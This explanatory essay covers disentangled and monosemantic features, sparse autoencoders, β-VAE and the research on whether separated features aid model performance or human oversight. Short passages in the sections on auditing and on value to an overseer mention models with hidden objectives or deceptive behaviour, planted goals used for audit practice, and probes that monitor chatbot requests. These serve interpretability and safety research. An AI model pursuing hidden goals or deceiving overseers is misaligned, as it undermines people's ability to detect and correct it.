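# The value of separated, interpretable features apart from task performance

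## What are separated features, and who are they valuable to?

A neural network computes with millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its job well. Nobody chooses the weights by hand or labels them, so people can know that a network works without knowing how. For more than a decade researchers have looked for networks, or descriptions of networks, in which each internal unit stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers who work on images call these units "disentangled representations". In more recent research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the usual term is "monosemantic features". The phrase "separated features" covers both.

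Early researchers hoped that separated features would help networks learn better and make them easier for people to understand. Evidence that they improve accuracy has been weak or disputed, but they may still be valuable to the people who inspect, correct and supervise networks.

### Activations, factors of variation and features

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the layer's activations, with one number for each neuron. We can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron.

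Suppose a program draws pictures of a single object and picks the object's shape, colour and position independently. These are factors of variation, which are properties of the data that can each change on their own. A network receives only pixels, and moving a red square sideways changes many pixels at once. An encoder network might compress each picture into a code of ten numbers. The code is disentangled if moving the square sideways changes only one of the numbers and recolouring it changes a different one. In an entangled code, either edit changes all ten. An entangled code may still contain everything needed to work out where the square is, but no single number gives its position.

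*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes observations as generated in two steps. The values of a few factors are set first, and then an observation is produced from them. When one factor changes, one coordinate of a disentangled code changes. The paper notes that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. Its measures of disentanglement require the true factors or many labels for them, which helps explain why the field has worked largely with artificial images.

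A language model does not come with a list of the factors it represents. It processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer holds an activation vector for every token. In the sentence "They had a picnic on the bank", the vector for "bank" might encode that the text is English, that the word is a noun, and that it means a riverside rather than a financial institution. Such a property is a feature if the network represents it, usually as a direction in activation space. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

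*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as any interpretable property that neurons encode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a feature be causally relevant, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it should change the behaviour associated with the concept it represents. This stricter definition excludes information that is present in the activations but does not affect what the model does.

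### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, so interpreting a network one neuron at a time does not work.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A toy case shows how this could work. Take a layer with two neurons and three concepts to represent: cake, French text and legal wording. Two dimensions have no room for three perpendicular directions, but three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart will fit:

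cake = (1, 0), French = (−0.5, 0.87), legal = (−0.5, −0.87)

The neuron that gives the first number now responds to all three concepts, so it is polysemantic. The directions also interfere with each other. When only cake is present, measuring along the French direction gives −0.5 instead of zero. This interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together, and in ordinary text most concepts are absent most of the time.

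Polysemanticity and superposition are nevertheless different. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that features can be perpendicular to one another, and so not interfere, without aligning with individual neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features even though the features do not overlap. Polysemantic neurons therefore do not prove superposition, which Barez and colleagues still class as a hypothesis for large language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extracted features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues treat superposition as a useful working theory and concede that it "still isn't that tested".

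Interpretability research has kept the older term "disentanglement." *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for converting polysemantic signals into monosemantic components, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use "feature disentanglement" in much the same way. But the image researchers trained the encoder itself to produce a disentangled code, which any later learner would have to work with. Language-model researchers instead mostly leave the trained model unchanged and build a second description of its activations.

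### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main tool for building that second description is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard form, in which x is an activation vector from one place in the model:

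encoder: h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

decoder: x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder first computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x for each dictionary entry, or SAE latent, using the weights in that entry's row of the matrix W_E. It then adds the vector b_E to these sums and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. The output, h, is much longer than x because the dictionary must have room for more concepts than the model has neurons. Wang and colleagues use dictionaries of about 16,000 latents.

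The decoder then computes x̂, an approximate reconstruction of x, from h. Each column of W_D is a direction in the model's activation space and belongs to one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by the matching entry of h, then adds the results and a constant offset b_D to get x̂.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the loss small on average over activations from a large body of text. The squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖₂², keeps the description close to the original. On its own, it would allow the SAE to use thousands of latents slightly for every token, which no one could read. The term ‖h‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in h, penalizes every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a rougher reconstruction. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more natural, but Barez and colleagues explain that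 this count provides no useful gradient for training, since its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They also note that an SAE could make every entry of h ten times smaller and every decoder column ten times longer, which would cut the penalty by nine tenths without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the columns at one.

For the toy layer, suppose the encoder rows and decoder columns both equal the three concept directions, with no offsets. If cake is present at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The three weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and h = (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns (2, 0) exactly. The two polysemantic neurons have become three latents with one concept each. If cake and French are both present at strength 2, then x = (1, 1.73) and h = (1, 1, 0). Because of interference, the reconstruction is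 only half as long as it should be.

The penalty also makes the trained SAE represent a concept as weaker than it is. With cake alone at strength 2, a latent value of a gives a loss of (2 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 2 − λ/2 rather than at 2. Several newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of h. According to Barez and colleagues, the version with the L1 penalty now serves mainly as a baseline, a simple method for others to beat.

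Neither term in the loss refers to meaning, so a latent begins as an unlabelled direction. Typically, a language model then drafts a description from passages on which the latent is active, and researchers check whether the description predicts the latent's activity on new passages. An SAE latent is therefore a candidate feature, which may not match a concept that the model being studied uses.

### Probing, steering and auditing

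A linear probe starts with a concept that a person has already chosen. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the model's activations on each, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Unlike training an SAE, this requires labelled data.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding something to its activations, or removing something from them, while it runs. With an SAE, one adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation x. Adding the direction of a "cake" latent should make the model more likely to write about cake.

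Auditing a model means looking for unwanted behaviour or goals that its developers may not know about. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes audits in which investigators try to find the root cause of a model's hidden objective by testing its behaviour, analysing its training data and using SAE tools. For practice, one group of researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and have others try to find it without telling them what it is.

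### Value to the model, to an overseer and to science

Separated features could be valuable to the model itself if they improve its task performance, which can be measured by accuracy, loss, generalization to new data, or the number of examples it needs. In the picture example, a learner that has to report the square's position could take it from one coordinate instead of working out how to combine ten. It might then need fewer labelled pictures and be less likely to mistake a change of colour for a change of position.

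Separated features could also be valuable to someone who oversees a model and has a specific task to do, such as finding a hidden goal, detecting harmful requests or removing a bias. The measure of that value is how well the overseer does the task with the features compared with the best simple method without them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging interpretability research largely in this way, by whether its insights lead people to useful decisions they would not otherwise have made. These people include developers, deployment engineers, clinicians and policymakers.

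The two overlap somewhat, since Orgad and colleagues count better model performance among the possible results of such decisions. A developer might use an interpretability method to find mislabelled training examples, remove them and train a more accurate model. The gain in accuracy would come from what the developer did with the information, so it would not show that separated features help a network to learn.

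Finally, separated features could be valuable to scientists who want to know how networks work, whether or not the knowledge has a use. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write about treating models as systems to study and not only as tools. Orgad and colleagues emphasize action, but they also regard exploratory work as essential to progress.

To have scientific value, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes. A tool can sometimes be useful to an overseer without meeting that standard. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the accepted account of its role is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) favours the pragmatic view that explanations are models to judge by how well they support prediction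 and control, which it contrasts with the search for the one true algorithm inside a network.

Researchers disagree about how far an overseer can ignore faithfulness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a test task is informative only if the method has picked out structure that also matters outside the test. This seems right for the hardest oversight tasks. Someone looking for deception cares most about situations that no test has covered, and a method that passed its tests by accident could fail there.

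### Two meanings of "downstream task"

Both research communities say that separated features should help with "downstream tasks", but they usually mean different things by it.

In the disentanglement literature, a downstream task is one that a model learns with the code as its input. Locatello and colleagues trained standard classifiers to recover the true factors from the codes. They measured sample efficiency by dividing the classifiers' average accuracy after 100 examples by their average accuracy after 10,000. Accuracy and this ratio both measure task performance. Locatello and colleagues also name interpretability and fairness as kinds of usefulness that their experiments did not examine.

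In the SAE literature, "downstream task" usually refers to an oversight task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls for testing interpretability methods on downstream tasks against strong baselines. Its examples from earlier work include removing bias from a classifier and finding misaligned features in a preference model, a model that has learned which answers people prefer. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, define a downstream task as one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. That definition would include ordinary image classification, but they chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot, including kinds of requests absent from the training examples.

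Both sorts of experiment train a small classifier on a network's internal representations and test how well it generalizes, but the classifier has a different role in each. In Locatello and colleagues' study it stands for the learner that disentanglement was supposed to help, while in Smith and colleagues' study it monitors a chatbot. The second study measures only the monitor's generalization, because the monitor's success or failure doesn't affect how well the chatbot answers its users.

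"Usually" has exceptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe SAE work that removes information about language from text embeddings, the vectors that search systems compare, to improve search across languages. That is task performance in the older sense. SAE papers also report "downstream cross-entropy", as in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Researchers measure it by replacing x with the reconstruction x̂ inside the running model and testing how well the model still predicts text. This checks the SAE's fidelity but doesn't measure whether an overseer could use the latents.

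A result about one kind of value, whether positive or negative, is therefore not a result about the other. Disentangled codes may be easier for an auditor to search even if they do not reduce the number of examples a classifier needs. A network trained from the start with separated coordinates might generalize better even if an SAE makes a poor monitor.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, applied a similar argument to the monitoring experiment in an online exchange about Smith and colleagues' post. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalize much better than an ordinary probe. The experiment would then test whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier, not whether the SAE had found the right ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that if the case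 for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The two positions are compatible, because an SAE could describe a model correctly without giving an overseer a reason to use it.

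## Did the original programme treat readability and performance as one goal?

One explanation for the weak results is that disentanglement researchers assumed that a code people can read is also the code a machine learns from best, and so never looked for separate evidence of each benefit. We can check this against three texts. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) made the general case for disentangling. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that most later techniques extended. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first formal definition.

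| Work | Benefits promised | What the work measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2012 | Better predictors, transfer between tasks, robustness | Nothing specific to disentangling; it cites error rates for deep learning in general |
| Higgins and colleagues, 2017 | Interpretability, transfer, faster learning, reasoning about new combinations | Pictures made by changing one coordinate at a time; a disentanglement score |
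| Higgins and colleagues, 2018 | Fewer examples, robustness, generalization | No benefit; one trained model illustrates the definition |

None of the three offers fairness as a reason to disentangle. That argument came later.

### A better input for the learner

Bengio and colleagues wrote for people who build predictors. They describe a good representation as, among other things, a useful input to a program that learns from labelled examples. They don't list human readability as an aim in their introduction or in their account of what makes a representation good.

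Bengio and colleagues argue for disentangling because it is uncertain which tasks a representation will have to serve. An image combines light sources, shapes and materials, and a shadow can look like the edge of an object that isn't there. Features that ignore lighting would avoid this error, but the same representation may also be needed for a task where lighting matters. They therefore conclude that it is safest to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. Each task can then use the few factors relevant to it.

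The cited results are impressive, but none compares a more disentangled code with a less disentangled one. Deep networks had cut the word error rate on one speech benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5%, and the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 26.1% to 15.3%. Learned representations had also won two transfer competitions, in which a system reuses what it learned on one task for another. The ImageNet network learned from labels alone, without the unsupervised stage that many researchers then used to discover underlying factors.

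*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes a more direct test. Gulcehre and Bengio devised an artificial task that none of the standard learning methods they tried could learn. A network could learn it once its input was a completely disentangled code. This is evidence that separation can help a learner, but it does not show that a network could find such a code by itself, or that many tasks are like this one.

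### The β-VAE objective and its cost

β-VAE is a variational autoencoder, or VAE, with one extra setting. Like a sparse autoencoder, a VAE has an encoder and a decoder, but its code is short (ten numbers for simple shapes, 32 for faces), and the encoder gives each number as a mean μ and a spread σ instead of an exact value. During training, the computer draws a code z at random from these ranges, and the decoder tries to reproduce the image x from it. Training maximizes

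L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction score, the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over draws of z. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for this image. The reference distribution p(z) has independent coordinates, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues used values from 4 to 250, depending on the images.

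For a single coordinate, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the coordinate carries no information about the image. To encode a square's position, the encoder has to move μ away from 0 and make σ small. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8. Encoding the position improves the overall objective if it raises the reconstruction score by more than 3.8 when β is 1, or by more than 15.2 when β is 4. Position usually meets this threshold, because drawing an object in the wrong place gets many pixels wrong. A detail that affects only a few pixels may not, in which case the encoder drops it and the reconstruction becomes blurrier.

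The trade-off arises because the penalty combines two quantities. Averaged over all images, it equals the information the code carries about the image plus the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the independent reference. Only the second quantity concerns independence, but β multiplies both, so raising β to get more independent coordinates also penalises information more heavily.

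If β is too high, the code has too little capacity for all the factors, so the network combines several of them and the code becomes entangled again. Higgins and colleagues report that a suitable β and architecture can often give both good separation and good reconstructions. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) proposes increasing the code's capacity gradually during training so that the network can learn one factor at a time.

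### What the β-VAE experiments measured

Higgins and colleagues expected disentangled codes to help with transfer, fast learning and zero-shot inference (reasoning about combinations of factors that were absent from training). Their 2017 experiments did not test whether a later learner gained these benefits. Their closest result was a generated picture of an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination missing from the training images. However, a forerunner of the 2017 paper, *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016), does report zero-shot inference from disentangled codes.

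The 2017 paper relies on two other kinds of evidence. First, the researchers changed one coordinate at a time and looked at the pictures the decoder produced. For chairs, one coordinate changed the width and another changed the leg style.

They also devised a numerical score, using 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares. A program picks one factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that match in size but vary in everything else. It encodes both images in each pair and averages the absolute differences between their codes. If one coordinate tracks size, its average difference will be close to zero, and a linear classifier can identify size as the fixed factor. The classifier was right 99.23% of the time with β-VAE codes, compared with 61.58% with ordinary VAE codes and 45.75% with raw pixels.

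Higgins and colleagues present this score as a measure of both independence and interpretability, and they include interpretability because the classifier is simple. But a simple classifier's success doesn't show that a person would understand the features. Principal component analysis, an old statistical method, scored 84.9%, above the 73.5% of InfoGAN, a rival method for disentangling. Yet Higgins and colleagues themselves warn that the components found by methods like principal component analysis may lack interpretability. Looking at the decoder's pictures comes closer to a test of readability, but the researchers did the looking themselves and had no task to perform using the code.

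### A definition without readability

In their 2018 paper, Higgins and colleagues focus on the learner. They begin by asking how intelligent agents can solve many kinds of task from little data, and they define disentanglement in terms of transformations of the world.

Their example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. Let w be the state of this world, and let f be the process that turns w into an image and then into a code. The code is disentangled if every transformation g satisfies

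f(g · w) = g · f(w)

and if the code splits into parts so that each kind of transformation changes only its own part. According to the equation, moving the object and then encoding the image gives the same result as encoding the image first and then making the corresponding change to the code.

A code can meet this definition and still be hard to read. A part may have several coordinates, its axes may point in any direction, and a steady movement of the object may produce irregular changes in the numbers. The definition also rules out splitting an object's rotation in space into rotations about three axes, which many people would find natural. Turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result if we reverse the order, so the three rotations are not independent and have to share one part of the code.

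### One set of factors for learner and reader

All three texts nevertheless assume that the world has its own division into factors. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people have named categories because the data cluster that way, and that brains discovered the clusters and culture passed them on. Higgins and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the factors behind an image are interpretable, and in 2018 that the structure of the world dictates a "natural" decomposition. If this is right, a learner that recovers the true factors will arrive at concepts people already use, and one code will suit both readability and performance.

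For that to work, the world must, among other things, favour one division over the alternatives, and symmetry alone doesn't settle which. Suppose that horizontal position x and colour c have the same number of steps, and that both return to the start after the last one. A code that stores x and c is disentangled, but so is one that stores x − c and c, if we take the basic transformations to be "move right" and "move right while changing colour". The first changes only x − c, and the second changes only c. Higgins and colleagues accept that such mixed decompositions are possible but call them unnatural. They expect agents to find the natural ones by acting in the world and noticing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) treats interaction as a requirement, which a network that learns from a fixed set of images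 cannot meet.

The favoured division must also show up in the data. β-VAE looks for factors that vary independently, but people's characteristics often vary together. When Higgins and colleagues trained it on photographs of celebrities, one coordinate ran from an elderly man to a younger woman. A coordinate that combines age and gender may describe those photographs efficiently, but it is little use to someone who wants to check how a model treats gender.

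For readability and performance to be one goal, the learner and the reader must also need the same level of detail. As Higgins and colleagues remark in the 2018 paper, finding a forest does not require a representation of each tree, so different tasks may call for different divisions. Finally, a code that mixes the factors must make learning harder. If a network can easily unmix them itself, separating them in advance will help the reader but won't change performance.

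### Conflation or an untested hypothesis?

The charge of conflating readability with performance fits the 2017 paper best. Higgins and colleagues measured interpretability by a classifier's success, and they presented interpretable codes as a step towards machines that learn and reason as people do. Evidence of one benefit could therefore be mistaken for evidence of the other. This was an easy mistake because anyone who accepts the shared premise has little reason to measure the two separately.

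The charge fits the other two texts poorly. Bengio and colleagues made a claim about learning that did not rest on readability, and they called it a hypothesis in the first sentence of their abstract. The 2018 definition does not mention a human reader. Even the 2017 paper distinguishes disentanglement from one kind of performance, warning that good reconstruction is a poor sign of a disentangled code.

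Later researchers also treated the benefits as separate. Locatello and colleagues list interpretable structure, learning from few examples, transfer, removing irrelevant variation and answering "what if" questions, and they cite different work for different items. They could therefore test one benefit without the others, and they found no sign that disentangled codes reduced the number of examples a learner needed.

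The programme therefore seems to have linked two goals with a hypothesis rather than mistaken one for the other. The hypothesis could be tested, but researchers were slow to test it. The 2017 paper ends by predicting significant improvements in transfer and fast learning, but reports no experiment on either. Readability received even less attention, as none of the three texts reports an experiment in which people used a disentangled code for a task.

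### What mechanistic interpretability kept

Researchers who study trained networks took up the search for separated features for a different purpose. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an image classifier neuron by neuron. They proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They meant these proposals both as factual claims and as advice about how to study networks.

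Polysemantic neurons were an obstacle to this plan. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues hoped to turn such neurons into "pure features", and they described this as essentially the problem disentanglement researchers were studying. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also notes the close link to disentanglement.

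The stated benefits, however, now went to the person doing the analysis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model in the hope of understanding the whole network through its parts. They list six uses for a good decomposition:

- working out what a feature contributes to an output
- monitoring the network for a particular feature
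- changing the network's behaviour in predictable ways
- showing that the network has learned some property of the data
- showing that it uses that property in a specific case
- designing inputs that activate a chosen feature

Bricken and colleagues expected a network with separated features to predict worse. In their example, a network has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and receives four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the network is right a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This helps explain why Bricken and colleagues gave up on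 building monosemantic language models and instead decomposed the activations of an ordinary one.

Much of the reversal comes from the number of features. The images of hearts, ovals and squares had five factors, and the β-VAE code had ten coordinates, so every factor could have its own coordinate. The language model's layer had 512 neurons, from which Bricken and colleagues extracted as many as 131,072 SAE latents. A network with more useful features than neurons can give each neuron a single feature only by discarding the rest. The 2017 β-VAE experiments hit a similar limit when the code had too little capacity for all the factors.

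Researchers still believed in a true set of features, but they now looked for it in the model instead of the world. This view relies less on existing human concepts, because people don't have to know a feature in advance as long as they can come to understand it. Olah and colleagues, for example, were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. They later concluded that these neurons help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds.

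Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would recover an idealized set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser version of this set. But they take no position on whether a network is really made of features or features are only a convenient description, and later work has given reasons for doubt. Toy networks avoid this problem because researchers can put known features into the data and check whether SAEs recover them. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), SAEs mostly did.

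## Why can a representation be easier to read without making the model better?

If a method finds the true factors and gives each one its own coordinate, whether predictions improve depends on the algorithm that learns from the representation. Many common algorithms predict just as well from a representation that mixes the factors, even though a person would find it much harder to read.

### A code rotated by 45 degrees

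Take pictures with two independent factors, position z₁ and brightness z₂, measured on the same scale. A learner, meaning any training algorithm that receives the code as input, has to predict the position, so y = z₁. The separated code is simply (z₁, z₂). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a mixed code:

c₁ = 0.71(z₁ − z₂)

c₂ = 0.71(z₁ + z₂)

A picture with position 3 and brightness 1 has the separated code (3, 1) and the mixed code (1.41, 2.83). A linear predictor of position multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. The best weights are (1, 0) for the separated code, which give 3 + 0 = 3, and (0.71, 0.71) for the mixed code, which give 1 + 2 = 3. The brightness terms in the mixed code cancel for every picture, so the two predictors always agree.

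Many learning algorithms also penalize large weights to keep the predictor from fitting chance patterns in the training examples. An L2 penalty depends on the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty depends on the L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Rotation doesn't change the L2 norm but can raise the L1 norm.

| Code | Best weights for y = z₁ | L2 norm | L1 norm | Coordinates to examine |
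|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 factors, separated | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 factors, rotated by 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 64 factors, separated | a single 1 and 63 zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 factors, mixed evenly | 64 weights of 1/8 or −1/8 | 1 | 8 | 64 |

The best predictor for a learner with an L2 penalty has the same penalty in either code, and the learner needs no more examples to find it in one than in the other. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, each update on the mixed code is a rotated copy of the matching update on the separated code, so the two predictors give the same outputs throughout training.

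Separating the factors does help a person who wants to know what the predictor relies on. With 64 separated factors, they find the one nonzero weight and check what its coordinate tracks. With the evenly mixed code, they have to examine all 64 coordinates, each of which changes whenever any factor does.

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove a more general version of this example's result about predictions. If a learner fits a linear predictor by maximum likelihood with no penalty, any reversible linear mixing of the code gives the same predictions, even if it stretches some directions. They also cite earlier work showing that many common methods, including next-token language models, determine their representations only up to such a mixing.

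Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, tested a code that mixed seven factors almost evenly. The factors came from the labels for photographs of a robot arm. In theory this code scores 0 out of 1 for disentanglement, and in practice it scored 0.13. Yet a linear probe recovered the factors almost perfectly. The paper also measured ease of use, which is high when a simple predictor recovers the factors as well as a complex one does. The mixed code scored 1.0 on this measure with neural-network probes.

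Codes learned from the photographs showed a similar gap. Replacing an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE raised the disentanglement score from 0.15 to 0.46, but ease of use rose only from 0.71 to 0.74.

### Learners that benefit from separate coordinates

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if rotating all its inputs, in both training and testing, leaves its predictions unchanged. Ng's examples include logistic regression with an L2 penalty, support vector machines with most kernels, and multilayer neural networks trained by backpropagation, provided that their starting weights favour no direction. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty and decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time are not rotationally invariant.

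In today's neural networks, the invariance is often only approximate. Adam, a popular training method, scales each weight's update separately, so the choice of axes can make some difference.

An invariant learner does not learn faster from a separated code, so it can need many more examples than a learner that is not invariant. Ng considered a task with n features in which the label is 1 if one particular feature exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the number of examples any invariant learner needs grows at least linearly with n. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with n.

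Roughly, the invariant learner has to search among all directions in the space, while the L1 penalty favours the axes. Choosing one of 1,000 axes takes only about ten yes-or-no answers. In Ng's simulation with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, the L1 learner's error stayed low, while the L2 learner's error approached 50%, no better than guessing.

Lachapelle and colleagues applied similar reasoning to disentangled codes. Suppose a learner may use only one coordinate to predict position. One coordinate is enough in the separated code. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, either coordinate alone captures half the variance in position, and in the evenly mixed code of 64 factors, each coordinate captures 1/64. Restricting the number of coordinates protects against overfitting whether the code is separated or mixed, but with a mixed code it also rules out the correct predictor.

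In their simulation, Lachapelle and colleagues found that disentanglement clearly helped when the task depended on 5% of the factors, the learner had an L1 penalty and training examples were very scarce. The benefit depended on all three conditions, and with enough examples every method they compared did about equally well.

This partly supports the original argument for disentangling. Bengio and colleagues expected each task to need only a few factors, and Lachapelle and colleagues quote them as the source of this assumption. But the assumption concerns only the task. The learner must also favour solutions that use few coordinates, and ordinary neural networks have no strong preference for them.

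Lachapelle and colleagues also built a method that encourages each task to use few coordinates, and tested it on a standard benchmark for classifying photographs from a handful of examples. Its accuracy was competitive but not exceptional, and each task used only a fraction of the representation. Someone inspecting one of these classifiers would therefore have fewer coordinates to examine.

### Why the data cannot pick out the readable code

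Rotation is also a problem when learning a separated code without labels. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for two or more independent factors, infinitely many reversible transformations mix every factor into every coordinate but leave the overall distribution of codes unchanged.

The simplest case is two factors that each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of a pair depends only on z₁² + z₂², and rotation preserves this sum. For the picture above, 3² + 1² and 1.41² + 2.83² both come to 10. A decoder for the mixed code can undo the rotation and then draw the picture. The resulting model produces exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities as the separated one, so a method that uses only pictures cannot distinguish the two models.

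The theorem also covers other distributions, such as uniform ones, for which a plain rotation would not work. It does not rule out success in practice, but Locatello and colleagues conclude that the method needs built-in preferences, or inductive biases, that suit the data.

The L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder is a preference of this kind. If one concept is active at strength 2, the separated code (2, 0) has an L1 norm of 2 and the rotated code (1.41, 1.41) has a norm of 2.83, so the penalty is lower for the separated code. If two concepts are both active at strength 2, the separated code (2, 2) has a norm of 4 and the rotated code (0, 2.83) has a norm of 2.83, so the penalty is lower for the mixed code. The penalty therefore selects the right axes only if the concepts usually occur separately.

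The theorem is a bigger problem for readability than for prediction. In the bell-curve example, an L2 learner predicts equally well from either code, but a person can't tell from the pictures alone whether a coordinate should represent position or position minus brightness. Some of the other transformations are curved, and these could also hurt prediction because a linear predictor can't undo them, though a more flexible predictor with enough labelled examples often can.

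Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a training run's starting point. When they chose settings by their score on one data set and measure, then applied them to another data set and measure, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time. A developer without labels might well train many models, including one with a readable code, and be unable to tell which one it is.

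### Tests of learning speed and accuracy, 2019 to 2024

Tests on the same models gave little support to the claim that separated codes help a later learner. Higher disentanglement scores correlated with better accuracy on the pictures of hearts, ovals and squares, and to some degree on one other data set, but weakly or not at all on the rest. Learners given higher-scoring codes did not reliably need fewer examples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and again could not confirm a benefit.

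Invariance can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two kinds of classifier in the 2019 study used decision trees, which should benefit from separate coordinates. Locatello and colleagues also cautioned that their methods had not reliably produced disentangled codes, so better-separated codes might have given different results.

Results were more favourable on a harder task. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles like those in some intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The learner has to work out which properties stay constant along the rows and choose the missing picture from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders and then 3,600 networks to solve the puzzles using the encoders' codes.

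Networks with more disentangled codes learned faster. The correlation was strong up to about 20,000 training steps but had mostly disappeared by 100,000. Van Steenkiste and colleagues call the early period the "few-sample regime", but each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000 puzzles. By the end of training, accuracy depended more on how well the original picture could be reconstructed from the code, which indicates how much information the code holds.

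But the encoders differed in more than the angle of their axes. A more disentangled code might also have contained more information about the factors, or made that information easier to extract. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations by repeating the puzzle experiment with 720 encoders and 7,200 puzzle-solving networks. Half the encoders used methods designed for disentanglement, and half used BYOL, a general-purpose method not designed to separate factors.

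The best BYOL codes did better than the best codes from the disentanglement methods in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. With one type of puzzle-solver, they reached 87.1% accuracy on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, compared with 84.8%. Yet on a disentanglement measure, the BYOL code scored 0.13 and the code from the disentanglement methods scored 0.60.

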